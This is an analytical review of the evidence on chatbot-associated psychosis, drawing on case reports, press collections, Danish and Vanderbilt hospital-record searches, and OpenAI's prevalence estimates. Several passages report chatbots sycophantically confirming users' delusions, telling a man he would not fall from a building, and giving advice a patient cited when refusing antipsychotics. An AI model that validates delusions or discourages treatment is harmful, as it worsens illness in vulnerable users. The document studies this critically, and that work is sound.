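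Even a chat log full of encouragement isn't enough to show that the chatbot's replies made someone worse, because that would require knowing what would have happened if it had replied differently. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (April 2026) points out that contradicting a delusion often fails to weaken it, so a more sensible chatbot might have made no difference. When the paper appeared, no study had ruled out that users' delusions would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot replied.

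This objection has less force against the claim that chatbots make treatment harder. The London man's transcript contains the advice he cited when he refused olanzapine, and he accepted the drug once he was on a ward that restricted his chatbot use. That is weak evidence of a successful dechallenge, because he had also just been detained, and weeks later he gave up olanzapine again while his care plan still restricted chatbots. The advice probably contributed to his first refusal, although he evidently could refuse without it. The 19-year-old's skipped doses are similar evidence, because antipsychotics are known to work and a reply that discourages someone from taking them can harm that person by leaving the illness untreated.

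The claim that a chatbot made a healthy person psychotic has much weaker support. The Danish student is the best candidate, but the formal criteria support a weaker conclusion than his doctors drew. On the Naranjo scale, his case gets 2 points for timing and 1 for the clinical examination. It gets none for recovery, because he began to calm down in hospital while ChatGPT was still confirming his beliefs. It also gets none on the question about other causes, because the published evidence doesn't rule out drugs or bipolar disorder. The total is 3, which makes ChatGPT a "possible" cause. If he stays well for many years without treatment, bipolar disorder will become a less likely explanation, and the evidence that ChatGPT caused his psychosis will be stronger.

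## Cases collected from the press, clinicians and published literature

Even for the Danish student, ChatGPT was rated only a "possible" cause, and one case cannot show what is typical. Researchers have therefore pooled accounts. This can reveal patterns that no single doctor would see, such as similar delusions in people who have never met, and factors that patients share besides chatbot use, such as lost sleep.

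Collections of cases leave out detail. The relapse of Pierre and colleagues' 26-year-old patient had several possible explanations besides ChatGPT, including lost sleep. Abesadze and colleagues list it in their table as "symptom recurrence with continued AI use after medication discontinuation". Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) likewise write in *Characterizing the spiral* that the case demonstrates relapse when she went back to the chatbot after stopping antipsychotics. Neither summary is false, but both make the relapse look like stronger evidence against the chatbot than her doctors thought it was.

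### Twenty stories from the news

The best-known collection appeared in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London who also co-wrote the report on the London man, compiled 20 accounts from the news media with his colleagues. The paper's title, as reported by Sim, includes the term "delusion co-creation", meaning that the user and chatbot build the false belief together.

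The project began with a smaller set of cases. For a preprint (a paper posted before peer review), the team used news articles from April to June 2025 that described 17 cases in detail, according to Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*. Choosing detailed stories helps in studying how a delusion develops, but it favours people who kept their messages, or whose families did, and who were willing to talk to a reporter.

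The delusions were grandiose, romantic or paranoid. Some people believed they were having a spiritual awakening, had a messianic mission or had uncovered a hidden truth about reality. Others mistook the chatbot's fluent conversation for love. In some accounts, the chatbot allegedly confirmed a user's suspicion of being watched. Many of the beliefs were also about the chatbot itself, which users thought was conscious or godlike.

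In some of the cases, Morrin's team saw the same pattern: people began by using the chatbot for everyday tasks, asked it personal or philosophical questions as their trust grew, and then became fixated. The Danish student's history fits this pattern well, but the 26-year-old woman's was too short to show it.

Morrin told Scientific American, in *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that the team's 17 cases showed clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thinking of the kind found in schizophrenia. These people may have had something different from the usual psychotic illnesses, or their other symptoms may have gone unreported, because news stories are much better at showing delusions. Saved messages often contain the delusion, but someone usually has to ask about hallucinations to find them, and a psychiatrist judges disordered thinking by listening to how the person talks. A reporter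 may do neither, and someone whose thinking was badly disordered would be difficult to interview.

The journal cases only partly support the observation. Hallucinations were uncommon in these cases too, but the 26-year-old was disorganised when she reached hospital, and several patients had the racing speech and sleeplessness of mania.

*Playing with the dials of belief*, a theoretical paper, describes "AI-associated delusions" as false beliefs built up between a person and an AI, often without the other symptoms of psychotic disorders. Olisaeloka and colleagues acknowledge that they based the scope of the term partly on the scarcity of hallucinations in the available accounts. This risks circularity, because if researchers look mainly for delusions without hallucinations, later collections will mainly contain such cases.

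### Which stories reach the news

A second review shows more clearly how the press selects cases. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for English or French articles about a specific person whose mental health had worsened around the time of chatbot use. They screened 214 articles and kept 71, which described 36 separate cases. Two people coded each article independently.

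Of the 61 articles for which the coders recorded the severity of the outcome, 40 described a death, mostly by suicide. The accounts of the nine patients with delusions or mania from the journals and Singapore report no deaths. Neither group represents chatbot users in general, because newspapers prefer to cover tragedies and doctors can treat and describe in detail only patients who reach a clinic alive.

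Lawsuits strengthen this preference. At least 42 of the 71 articles mentioned one. Chung and colleagues point out that a lawsuit gives a journalist a ready-made story, named people and often chat transcripts. All the articles in the review date from mid-September 2025 to mid-January 2026, and in November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI. The search covered articles from November 2022 onwards, but the reviewers looked only at the first 100 results for each query, which probably favoured recent news. The review therefore contains none of the spring 2025 articles that Morrin's team based its preprint on, though some of the same people may appear in both.

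Medical history, which matters most for judging cause, was usually missing. The coders found no information about earlier mental illness in 38 of the 71 articles and left the entry blank for nine more. Only four articles mentioned another possible explanation for what had happened. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of 61 articles, and police or medical documents were the main evidence in one.

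The review's percentages can also mislead, because they count articles rather than people. Its abstract reports suicide in 35 of 61 "cases", but there were only 36 cases in all, so the 61 must be articles. If eight newspapers cover one person's death, and two people who recover get one article each, then eight of the ten articles (80%) describe a death, although only one of the three people died. All ten of the review's articles about the companion service Character.AI concerned minors, but they may describe only a few children.

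Chung and colleagues say that they cannot calculate a rate of harm from their numbers and that they verified none of the events, but they think the consistency of the stories points to a credible risk. Consistency would be good evidence if the stories were independent. When many of them cover the same lawsuits, and the lawyers are making similar arguments, the stories will agree whether or not the claims are true.

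### Clinicians' own counts

Clinicians can at least examine the people they count. Sakata had admitted a dozen such patients by August 2025. Pierre has spoken of a handful, and Julia Sheffield, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, has spoken of seven. These are informal counts from practice, and clinicians have no shared rule for what qualifies as a case. One may count anyone who mentions ChatGPT during a psychotic episode, while another may count only patients whose delusions grew during long conversations. Some patients could also be in more than one count, since Sakata works at UCSF with Sarma, who wrote the 26-year-old's case report with Pierre.

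In January 2026, *The New York Times* published the largest informal survey. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences with patients who used chatbots, and over 30 of them reported emergencies. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises the experiences as overwhelmingly negative, though some were positive. The proportion reporting emergencies, about a third, cannot be generalised to all American therapists, because those who have treated a memorable case have more reason to talk to a reporter.

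The survey still shows that the emergencies were not invented by a few families or lawyers, because more than 30 clinicians reported them and clinicians can recognise psychosis. As with the case reports, though, most of these clinicians could not establish whether the chatbot had caused it.

The same article gives one count with a denominator, from a forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis, who linked chatbots to two of about 30 people she had evaluated in the previous year. That is about 7%, but the group is so small that, from chance alone, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. Forensic psychiatrists mostly assess people in legal trouble, so the figure is a poor guide to how common such links are among ordinary patients.

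Other clinicians have a different impression. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that what he and his colleagues see in emergency departments and outpatient clinics "seems very different" from the press accounts. Both impressions could be right if cases are rare and unevenly spread. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that Vanderbilt clinicians searched the hospital's records after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions.

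### How a count grows without new patients

The review by Abesadze and colleagues, published in July 2026, gives a misleading total. Its abstract describes an analysis of 35 reported instances in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of AI use, and its introduction calls them "35 clinical cases", but its table lists 35 publications. Case 13 is the press review by Chung and colleagues, which covers 36 people. Case 17 is Østergaard's 2023 editorial, which describes hypothetical patients. Case 21 is an expert letter, and Case 22 is a review of other research.

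Several entries are unrelated to psychosis or to modern chatbots. Case 34 is an experiment from 2005, about 17 years before ChatGPT. Case 32 is a study of 36,070 adults who used Woebot, an automated therapy program, and formed a bond with it about as strong as patients form with human therapists. The entry for Case 8, a survey of 1,004 Chinese students, lists delusions and paranoia as the clinical presentation, but the rest of the entry concerns depression and dependence on chatbots.

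At most eight of the 35 entries describe particular patients or users. One is the bromide poisoning, and another is a Danish series of 38 patients found through a records search. The table labels each entry by type of evidence, and Abesadze and colleagues write that they did not treat opinion pieces as equal to clinical reports. But a reader who sees only the abstract will think that all 35 entries are cases of psychosis.

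Case 5 shows how a news story can turn into a clinical report. The table describes a 56-year-old man whose paranoia ended in a homicide and suicide, and labels the source a "case-based clinical report". That source is Augustin's German article, which took its examples from American newspapers. The man is almost certainly Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in 2025. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin quote his conversations with ChatGPT from press reports, and Olisaeloka and colleagues mention what appears to be the same killing without naming him, so a reader of all these papers could easily count him more than once.

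The case of Eugene Torres, the Manhattan accountant in the *New York Times* story of June 2025, has been retold just as widely. He asked ChatGPT whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it completely, and it assured him that he would not fall. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a press roundup, retells the exchange. Augustin and colleagues also retell it but cite Morrin's review, so a reader checking the source has to go back a further step to reach the newspaper.

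The same person can also appear in news reports, a lawsuit and a journal. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man who began by using ChatGPT for his son's homework and became convinced within three weeks that he had invented a groundbreaking formula. They cite a Canadian television report on his suit against OpenAI. Augustin and colleagues mention a 47-year-old who had talked with a chatbot for more than 300 hours and is probably the same man.

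Databases also repeat cases already reported elsewhere. The OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025) is an entry in an official monitor of AI incidents, but it is based on the *Rolling Stone* feature and Reddit posts, and an AI wrote the summary. *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), from the American policy institute RAND, refers to another collection, in which the institute's researchers analysed 43 cases.

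Adding up such totals can greatly overstate the number of people involved. Morrin's project has produced three totals: 17 cases in the preprint, 20 in the journal article, and about 15 in a later conference abstract by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), *Delusions by design*. Together with the 36 cases from Chung and colleagues and RAND's 43, these come to 131. If the two smaller counts from Morrin's project are earlier versions of the 20, the three separate collections contain at most 99 people, and if the collections overlap as much as possible, only 43. Nobody has published a list that matches the names across the collections.

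### A review that graded its evidence

Diel, Torous and colleagues published a more careful synthesis in August 2026, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. They searched five databases and included 119 articles. A scoping review maps what researchers have studied without trying to calculate the size of an effect.

Only seven of the 119 articles dealt with AI psychosis. Six offered theories or opinions, and the seventh tested how chatbots reply to simulated users with growing delusions. Diel and colleagues therefore call the research on AI psychosis largely speculative.

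Diel and colleagues graded each article by its design, for instance as conceptual, a survey or an experiment. The grade indicates what kind of question a study could answer, but they did not assess quality or bias, so a careful survey and a careless one receive the same grade. Their searches ended in November 2025, just before the first detailed journal report of delusions. The lack of psychosis cases in the review was accurate for that date but out of date when the review appeared nine months later.

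The evidence was better for other harms. A few experiments found that people who leave mental work to a chatbot perform worse on later tasks. Research on emotional dependence was mostly correlational. However, one study followed 3,843 adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. Dependence is not psychosis, but the result suggests that mental illness can come before heavy chatbot use.

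### Shared themes and the idea of a syndrome

The themes shared by the press accounts cannot establish a new syndrome, which is a group of symptoms that regularly occur together, usually with a similar course. This is partly because researchers searched for people whose delusions involved chatbots, so the cases would share that theme whether or not a syndrome existed.

The themes also predate chatbots. National Geographic's *What is AI-induced psychosis?* points out that they match the recognised types of delusional disorder, a diagnosis for people whose main symptom is one or more delusions. Morrin himself told Scientific American that they mirror long-standing patterns. To show that chatbot cases are distinctive, researchers would need to compare them with cases of psychosis in people who did not use chatbots. Suppose that 12 of 20 people in a chatbot collection had grandiose delusions,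 and so did 60% of patients with similar illnesses who did not use chatbots. Grandiose delusions would then be equally common in both groups.

The diagnoses of patients whom doctors examined also varied, from drug-induced mania to bipolar disorder and first-episode psychosis. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary, concludes that AI psychosis is most likely not a new diagnosis.

The same commentary acknowledges that interactivity sets chatbots apart from older media. This could make them a new influence on long-known illnesses. A chatbot might encourage grandiose ideas in someone with mania and paranoid ideas in someone with schizophrenia, harming both patients even though they have different illnesses.

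### Why the press accounts still matter

The press accounts still have value. Morrin's team gathered its first 17 stories months before any journal published a detailed report of such delusions. Reporters also obtained many chat logs, whereas logs were available for only four of the nine patients with delusions or mania.

The press stories gave researchers specific things to look for, including sycophantic replies and delusions about conscious machines, and doctors then found patients who fitted the description. These later cases are weaker confirmation than they seem, because doctors, families and some of the patients had already read the stories. But the press coverage also brought out evidence that a hospital had missed. The Danish student's chat log reached his psychiatrist only because the student had read a newspaper article.

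## Searches of hospital records and the question of frequency

A search of hospital records covers everyone the hospital treated, so it can find patients who never appeared in a case report or news story. It also provides a denominator, the number of people among whom the cases arose. Researchers in Denmark and Tennessee have published such searches. Both groups found few cases, but a record search finds only what patients mentioned and staff wrote down.

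### The Danish search

Østergaard's group searched the records of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which provide inpatient, outpatient and emergency care for about 1.4 million people. The search covered all 53,974 patients who had at least one contact with the services between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025. Their median age was 27, and staff wrote 10,712,856 notes about them in that time.

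The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that they had asked ChatGPT to list. The list includes "ChatGBT" twice but omits "ChatGTP" as a single word, an easy typo to make. They did not search for "AI" or the names of other chatbots.

The researchers found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of them read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They counted a patient as possibly harmed if the chatbot might have contributed to the symptoms. It could have done so by reinforcing a delusion or becoming its subject, stimulating mania, helping someone with an eating disorder focus on calories, or answering questions about suicide methods. By this standard, 38 patients were possibly harmed. The main problem was delusions for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and an eating disorder for five. Mania, obsessions, depression, anxiety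 and a few other categories had fewer than five patients each. Danish privacy rules prevented the researchers from giving exact numbers for these smaller categories or describing any patient.

Delusions were the largest category of harm, but 27 of the 38 patients had a different main problem. Aarhus University's press release, *New research*, nonetheless describes the harm as primarily worsened delusions.

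The notes also described 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive. Some used a chatbot to learn about their illness or talk through their problems, and others used one for company. Another 20 used one for practical tasks. Staff have more reason to record harmful use than helpful use, so these numbers don't show that chatbots harm about as many patients as they help. For example, a nurse who hears that a patient asked ChatGPT about suicide methods will write it down, but she has little reason to record that it helped him plan his meals.

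BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* uses the wrong denominator for such a count. The article says that AI eased loneliness in only 32 of 54,000 patients, and that this contradicts the idea that chatbots could help lonely people. But easing loneliness was one of several constructive uses among the 32, and nobody had asked the other patients whether they used a chatbot. The article also says the study found that longer use did more harm, but the researchers counted notes and had no measure of how long anyone used a chatbot.

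### The Vanderbilt search

Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville searched only for psychosis, among 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. These patients had more than 578,000 encounters with the hospital, according to an article on a Russian science news site, *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026).

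The keywords included "AI" as well as "ChatGPT". This made the search broader than the Danish list but brought in many irrelevant notes, partly because doctors also use "AI" for aortic insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. The researchers discarded irrelevant records and those of patients whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis, leaving 187 encounters with 73 patients aged 17 to 81.

Three raters read the notes and classed 28 patients as having AI psychosis, meaning that chatbot use appeared to have made their symptoms worse. Another 17 had used chatbots for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence of chatbot use.

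The neutral users help show what distinguishes psychotic patients who come to harm with a chatbot from those who don't. The patients with AI-themed delusions help distinguish using AI from merely having delusions about it. There were as many of them as patients with AI psychosis, so counting every delusion about AI would have doubled the total. However, some of them may have used chatbots without telling anyone, since the notes show only that staff recorded no use.

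All three groups consist of psychotic patients whose notes mention AI, so comparing them can't show whether chatbot users become psychotic more often than non-users.

Nineteen of the 28 patients were men, but that is also little evidence about chatbots. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of new psychotic illness and found the risk 1.44 times as high in men as in women. At that ratio, 16 or 17 of any 28 new patients would be men.

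### First episodes

Seventeen of the patients with AI psychosis (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users (18%) and eight of the 28 with AI-themed delusions (29%). Because the AI psychosis group was small, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. Still, the gap between this group and the neutral users is unlikely to be due to chance. If the groups did not really differ, a gap at least this large would arise about six times in 1,000 (p = 0.006).

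The difference from the patients with AI-themed delusions is less certain, with a p-value of 0.03. The researchers also compared earlier psychiatric admissions, prescriptions, suicide attempts, age and diagnosis. With six comparisons, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one p-value will fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck.

Bias is a bigger concern than chance. As Лищук describes the method, the researchers checked whether staff had documented chatbot use when the patient first came in with psychotic symptoms. Someone who fell ill in 2015 could not meet that criterion, because ChatGPT did not yet exist. The patients with AI psychosis were younger than the others, so they were more likely to have fallen ill after its release. Their age may account for part of the difference.

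Staff also ask different patients different questions. When a 22-year-old becomes psychotic for the first time, doctors take a long history and look for anything that might have triggered it. They are less likely to do this for a man they have treated for 20 years, and may not find out that he uses ChatGPT until he mentions getting a recipe from it. This difference in questioning alone would make harmful chatbot use seem typical of first episodes and harmless use seem typical of established illness.

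Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that early psychosis is confusing and that people at this stage are "hungry for answers", which makes them vulnerable to a chatbot. This explanation is plausible. In her account, the illness comes first and the chatbot can then make it worse.

The raters' judgement of the chatbot's role mostly fits this. They thought it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients (64%), was the object of the delusions in six, had acted as a catalyst that brought on new symptoms in only three, and had acted as a co-author in one. At least seven of the 18 amplifier patients must have been in a first episode, since the other roles account for only ten patients. "Existing symptoms" must therefore often have meant symptoms from earlier in the same episode. In the Harvard Gazette, Torous reserves the amplifier role for patients with a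 documented history of psychosis or delusions, so he would have counted differently.

The number of cases in which a chatbot was a catalyst is particularly uncertain. Sheffield described one patient to *The New York Times*, in an article reprinted as Telegraph India's *Message and a Bot*. The woman had no history of mental illness and asked ChatGPT about a major purchase she was worried about. After it validated her worries for days, she became convinced that businesses were colluding to have the government investigate her. ChatGPT may have been a catalyst if her initial worry was ordinary, but it was an amplifier if that worry was an early symptom.

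### Cases after the release of GPT-4o

Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 24 came to the hospital after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* mentions this timing in its conclusions and calls GPT-4o "more sycophantic", so a reader could easily infer that the model caused the increase in cases.

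The search covered about 40 months, 23 of them after the release. The hospital recorded about one case every four months before the release and about one a month after it, a four- to fivefold increase. If cases had arrived at a steady pace, about 16 of the 28 would have come after the release.

ChatGPT's audience grew even faster, from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million by October 2025. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* attributes the latter figure to OpenAI's chief executive. If the risk to each user had stayed the same, growth alone could have produced an increase of that size.

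Doctors who had read about AI psychosis were also more likely to ask patients about chatbots and record the answers. The news stories began in spring 2025, and Sheffield's patients started telling her about their chatbot conversations that summer, more than a year after GPT-4o came out.

It is also unclear how many of the patients used GPT-4o. Only 15 of the 28 were matched by the keyword "ChatGPT", and GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, eight months before the search period ended.

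Notes about harmless use could help separate these explanations. More users and more alert clinicians should increase notes about harmless uses, such as recipes, as well as notes about delusions, while a more sycophantic model should increase only the notes about delusions. A better test would be for a clinic to ask every patient about chatbots and compare those who used GPT-4o with those who used another chatbot in the same months.

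In Denmark, the number of notes that mentioned chatbots also rose over time. Østergaard told Aarhus University that part of the rise is probably due to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users had submitted as feedback, the share with at least moderate potential to do so rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the models, because different people may have begun leaving feedback and users may have come to trust AI more. The timing of the Vanderbilt cases should be interpreted with the same caution.

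### Why neither search gives a rate

The crude proportions are simple to calculate:

Denmark: 38 ÷ 53,974 = 0.07%, or about one patient in 1,400

Vanderbilt: 28 ÷ 215,712 = 0.013%, or about one patient in 7,700

Neither is an incidence rate, which measures how often new cases arise among people who could become cases:

incidence rate = new cases ÷ (people at risk × years of observation)

The searches provide none of these three quantities. They count existing illnesses that got worse along with new ones, and only the cases that staff wrote down. Only people who use a chatbot are at risk of harm from one, and neither hospital knows how many of its patients do. The Danish denominator may include patients whose only contact was in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT's release on 30 November. The length of observation also varies, but a patient who visited an emergency department once counts the same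 as someone who saw a psychiatrist every week for three years.

The Danish proportion is more than five times the Vanderbilt one, mostly because the studies defined harm differently. Østergaard's group counted eating disorders, self-harm and anxiety, whereas Bergson and colleagues counted only psychosis. If the Danish count includes only the 11 patients with delusions, the proportion falls to 0.02%, about one and a half times the Vanderbilt figure.

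Even then, the two figures are not comparable. The Danish patients were all in the care of specialist psychiatric services. The Vanderbilt denominator was everyone who received mental health care at the medical centre, and many of them presumably had depression or anxiety and were unlikely to become psychotic. If 5% of the Vanderbilt patients, or about 10,800 people, had a psychotic illness, the same 28 cases would be 0.26% of psychotic patients, 20 times the published proportion. The searches also used different keywords and ended ten months apart, while chatbot use was growing fast.

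### How many cases the notes could miss

A search of hospital records can miss cases, a problem called under-ascertainment. A case is counted only if the clinician learns that the patient uses a chatbot and writes it down, and the search then finds the note.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that clinicians learn of the chatbot in 30% of cases, record it in half of those, and use wording that the search picks up 80% of the time. The share of cases that survive all three steps is:

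0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.12

If 28 cases are 12% of the total, the total is 28 ÷ 0.12, or about 233. Of those 233 patients, 70 would have told their clinician, 35 would have a note about it, and the search would find 28.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If clinicians learned of the chatbot in 60% of cases and recorded it in 80% of those, and the search found 95% of the notes, the total would be about 61 cases. If they learned of it in 10% of cases and recorded it in 30% of those, and the search found 80% of the notes, the total would be nearly 1,200. No published study has measured these percentages for chatbots.

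"ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for 15 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, so a search for that word alone might have found little more than half of them. The Danish search also included "chatbot", so it probably found a larger share of relevant patients, but it would still have missed a note that said only that the patient "talks to an AI".

Far more patients appear to use chatbots than tell their clinicians about it or have it recorded in their notes. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% had consulted generative AI about their mental health. At that rate, about 7,000 of the Danish patients would have done so, but only 126 had notes that mentioned chatbots for any reason. The estimate of 7,000 may be much too high, because the survey was of young people and the Danish search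 covered some time before ChatGPT existed. Even a tenth of that estimate, however, would be more than five times the number found in the notes.

Scaling up the number of harmed patients, 38, by the same factor would be wrong, because harm is more likely than ordinary use to come up in a consultation, and more likely to be recorded in the notes when it does.

Kahlon and colleagues point out that in some reported cases, patients disclosed that they had talked with a chatbot but not what was said. The Danish student had mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but nobody asked him more about it. A search might find a note about a patient like him, but a rater reading it might see no reason to suspect harm.

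Sheffield, a psychologist, had seen seven patients by the end of 2025. If all seven are among the 28, she saw a quarter of the cases in a large medical centre. Colleagues may have referred patients to her because she specialises in delusions, or other clinicians may have had similar patients and never asked them about chatbots.

None of these calculations includes people who never sought psychiatric care. The raters may also have overcounted by including patients whose illness would have been just as bad without a chatbot. A corrected total of 233 would therefore be an estimate of how many patients looked like cases of AI psychosis, not of how many a chatbot harmed.

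### Psychosis that would have happened anyway

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some will become psychotic by coincidence. The expected number is easy to estimate roughly because epidemiologists have measured the incidence of psychosis for decades.

Jongsma and colleagues combined studies published from 2002 to 2017, nearly all of them about people who fell ill long before ChatGPT. They arrived at 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people per year, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7. At a round 25 per 100,000, ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would include:

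800,000,000 × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 200,000 new cases a year

About 3,800 people a week would become psychotic for the first time even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The confidence interval for the yearly number is 176,000 to about 254,000.

The uncertainty is wider than that. The pooled figure applies to people aged 18 to 64, and 79% of the studies came from Europe, but ChatGPT is used worldwide. Rates varied about tenfold between settings, and studies based on registers of a whole population reported much higher rates than studies of people who contacted a particular service.

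Age matters most here, because psychosis often begins in youth. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts*, a study in Ontario, Canada found 99.7 new diagnoses per 100,000 people aged 14 to 20 in 2023. That is about four times the rate used above, even though the study did not count psychosis in mood disorders such as bipolar disorder. If ChatGPT's users are younger than the general population, 200,000 is probably too low.

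A minority of these people will be using a chatbot heavily when they fall ill. If one user in 100 talks to ChatGPT for several hours a day, and these heavy users have only the average risk of psychosis, about 2,000 of them would become psychotic each year by coincidence. Many of their chat logs would contain delusional ideas. By early 2026, reporters at *The New York Times* had documented more than 50 psychological crises linked to chatbots, according to Telegraph India. At the rate estimated here, that many cases could occur by coincidence in less than two weeks.

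The calculation shows only that a number of cases, even a large one, is no evidence of an effect until someone compares it with the number expected. It does not show that the 50 were coincidences, and it does not rule out Pierre's view. He told the newspaper that the idea that all these delusions would have happened anyway "just doesn't hold water".

By the same arithmetic, a large effect could go unnoticed. If chatbots raised every user's risk of psychosis by a tenth, they would cause 20,000 extra cases a year worldwide. A clinic that normally sees 100 new patients a year would see 110, or fewer if some of its patients did not use chatbots. But that number commonly varies by about ten from year to year by chance alone, so the clinic's staff would have no reason to think that anything had changed.

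National statistics might detect such an increase because they cover far more people, but the rate was already changing before chatbots arrived. In Ontario, the rate among people aged 14 to 20 rose by 60% from 62.5 per 100,000 in 1997, and almost all of that period was before ChatGPT. The rate fell among people aged 21 to 50. The University of Ottawa's *More Ontarians are being diagnosed with psychosis* mentions early drug use and older parents as possible reasons for the rise. If the rate among teenagers rises again, researchers will have to work out how much of the increase would have happened without chatbots.

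### What OpenAI's estimate counts

OpenAI estimated from conversations, not from patients, that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company also found such signs in 0.01% of messages. The crude proportion in the Danish search was also 0.07%, but this is a coincidence. OpenAI's figure is a share of ChatGPT's weekly users, while the Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients with chatbot-related problems over almost three years, and for most of those patients the main such problem was not psychosis or mania.

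| Source | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish search | Patients possibly harmed, any psychiatric problem | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 0.07% |
| Danish search | Patients possibly harmed, mainly delusions | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 0.02% |
| Vanderbilt search | Patients with AI psychosis | 215,712 patients in mental health care | 0.013% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a given week | 0.07% |
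| OpenAI | Messages with such signs | All messages | 0.01% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1.5 million Claude conversations | Under 0.1% |

OpenAI's percentage comes to 560,000 people, nearly 150 times the 3,800 or so who would be expected to become psychotic for the first time in an average week. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's includes people who have been ill for years, people with mania, and people the system flags by mistake. As many as 3% of people develop a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives, according to Telegraph India, so some users can be expected to mention their symptoms in any given week.

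A sign of psychosis in a message is not enough for a diagnosis. A person who types that the neighbours are putting thoughts into his head may be psychotic, or he may be writing a novel, testing the chatbot or quoting someone else. To tell the difference, a psychiatrist would ask how long this had been going on, how he was sleeping and what drugs he had taken, and would watch how he spoke. A person with a firm delusion may also show no sign of it in a message. The woman in Budapest who believed that her husband was writing the chatbot's replies could have kept discussing her marriage in ordinary language.

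OpenAI consulted clinicians about its definitions but has not shown how well the resulting system identifies people who are ill. The company reports that experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether the users were psychotic. OpenAI also warns that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve.

The percentages apply to a single week, and the same person may show signs in many weeks, so multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total. Telegraph India reports OpenAI's estimate of users with possible suicidal intent, 0.15%, as a monthly figure, although the company published it as a weekly one. The number of different people would be higher over a month, but OpenAI has not disclosed by how much.

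OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate for psychosis and mania. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that ChatGPT now has more than 900 million weekly users. Applying the old percentage to 900 million gives 630,000, but the percentage could be higher or lower by now because OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and changed its default model, and ChatGPT's audience may have changed too.

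The figures for Claude use a different unit. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations, so one person with 50 troubling conversations counts 50 times. Because they also measured the potential for harm, a conversation in which Claude confirms a user's story of persecution counts even if the user never believed it. They saw signs that the user was severely vulnerable in about one conversation in 300, much more often than they saw severe potential to distort beliefs.

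### The dispute over frequency

Østergaard thinks the problem is more common than most people believe. He told Aarhus University that his group's search had found only "the tip of the iceberg", because it could identify only cases that staff had described in the records. He is almost certainly right that the search missed cases, but it doesn't show how many, so nobody knows whether most cases were missed, as the metaphor implies.

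Torous expected a wave of patients but never saw one, and he thinks chatbots are very rarely the catalyst for psychosis. He also told the Harvard Gazette that people are not coming to hospital and saying that AI caused their illness. That is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because people often do not think they are ill during a psychotic episode. The London man, for example, thought his brain had been perfected.

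Østergaard and Torous disagree less than the headlines suggest. Østergaard mainly warns that chatbots might strengthen delusions in people who already have schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or another severe mental illness. Torous accepts that this happens, but doubts that chatbots cause illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The Vanderbilt raters judged the chatbot to be an amplifier six times as often as a catalyst, which fits both views.

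Torous thinks the lack of cases in emergency departments suggests that the press has exaggerated, while Østergaard thinks it suggests that staff are not asking about AI. If chatbots had doubled the number of people with new psychosis, clinics would have noticed whether or not they asked about AI, so the lack of a surge is good evidence against a very large effect. It is weak evidence against a 10% rise, however, and it reveals little about patients who were already ill and got worse, because relapses are common and each one has several possible explanations.

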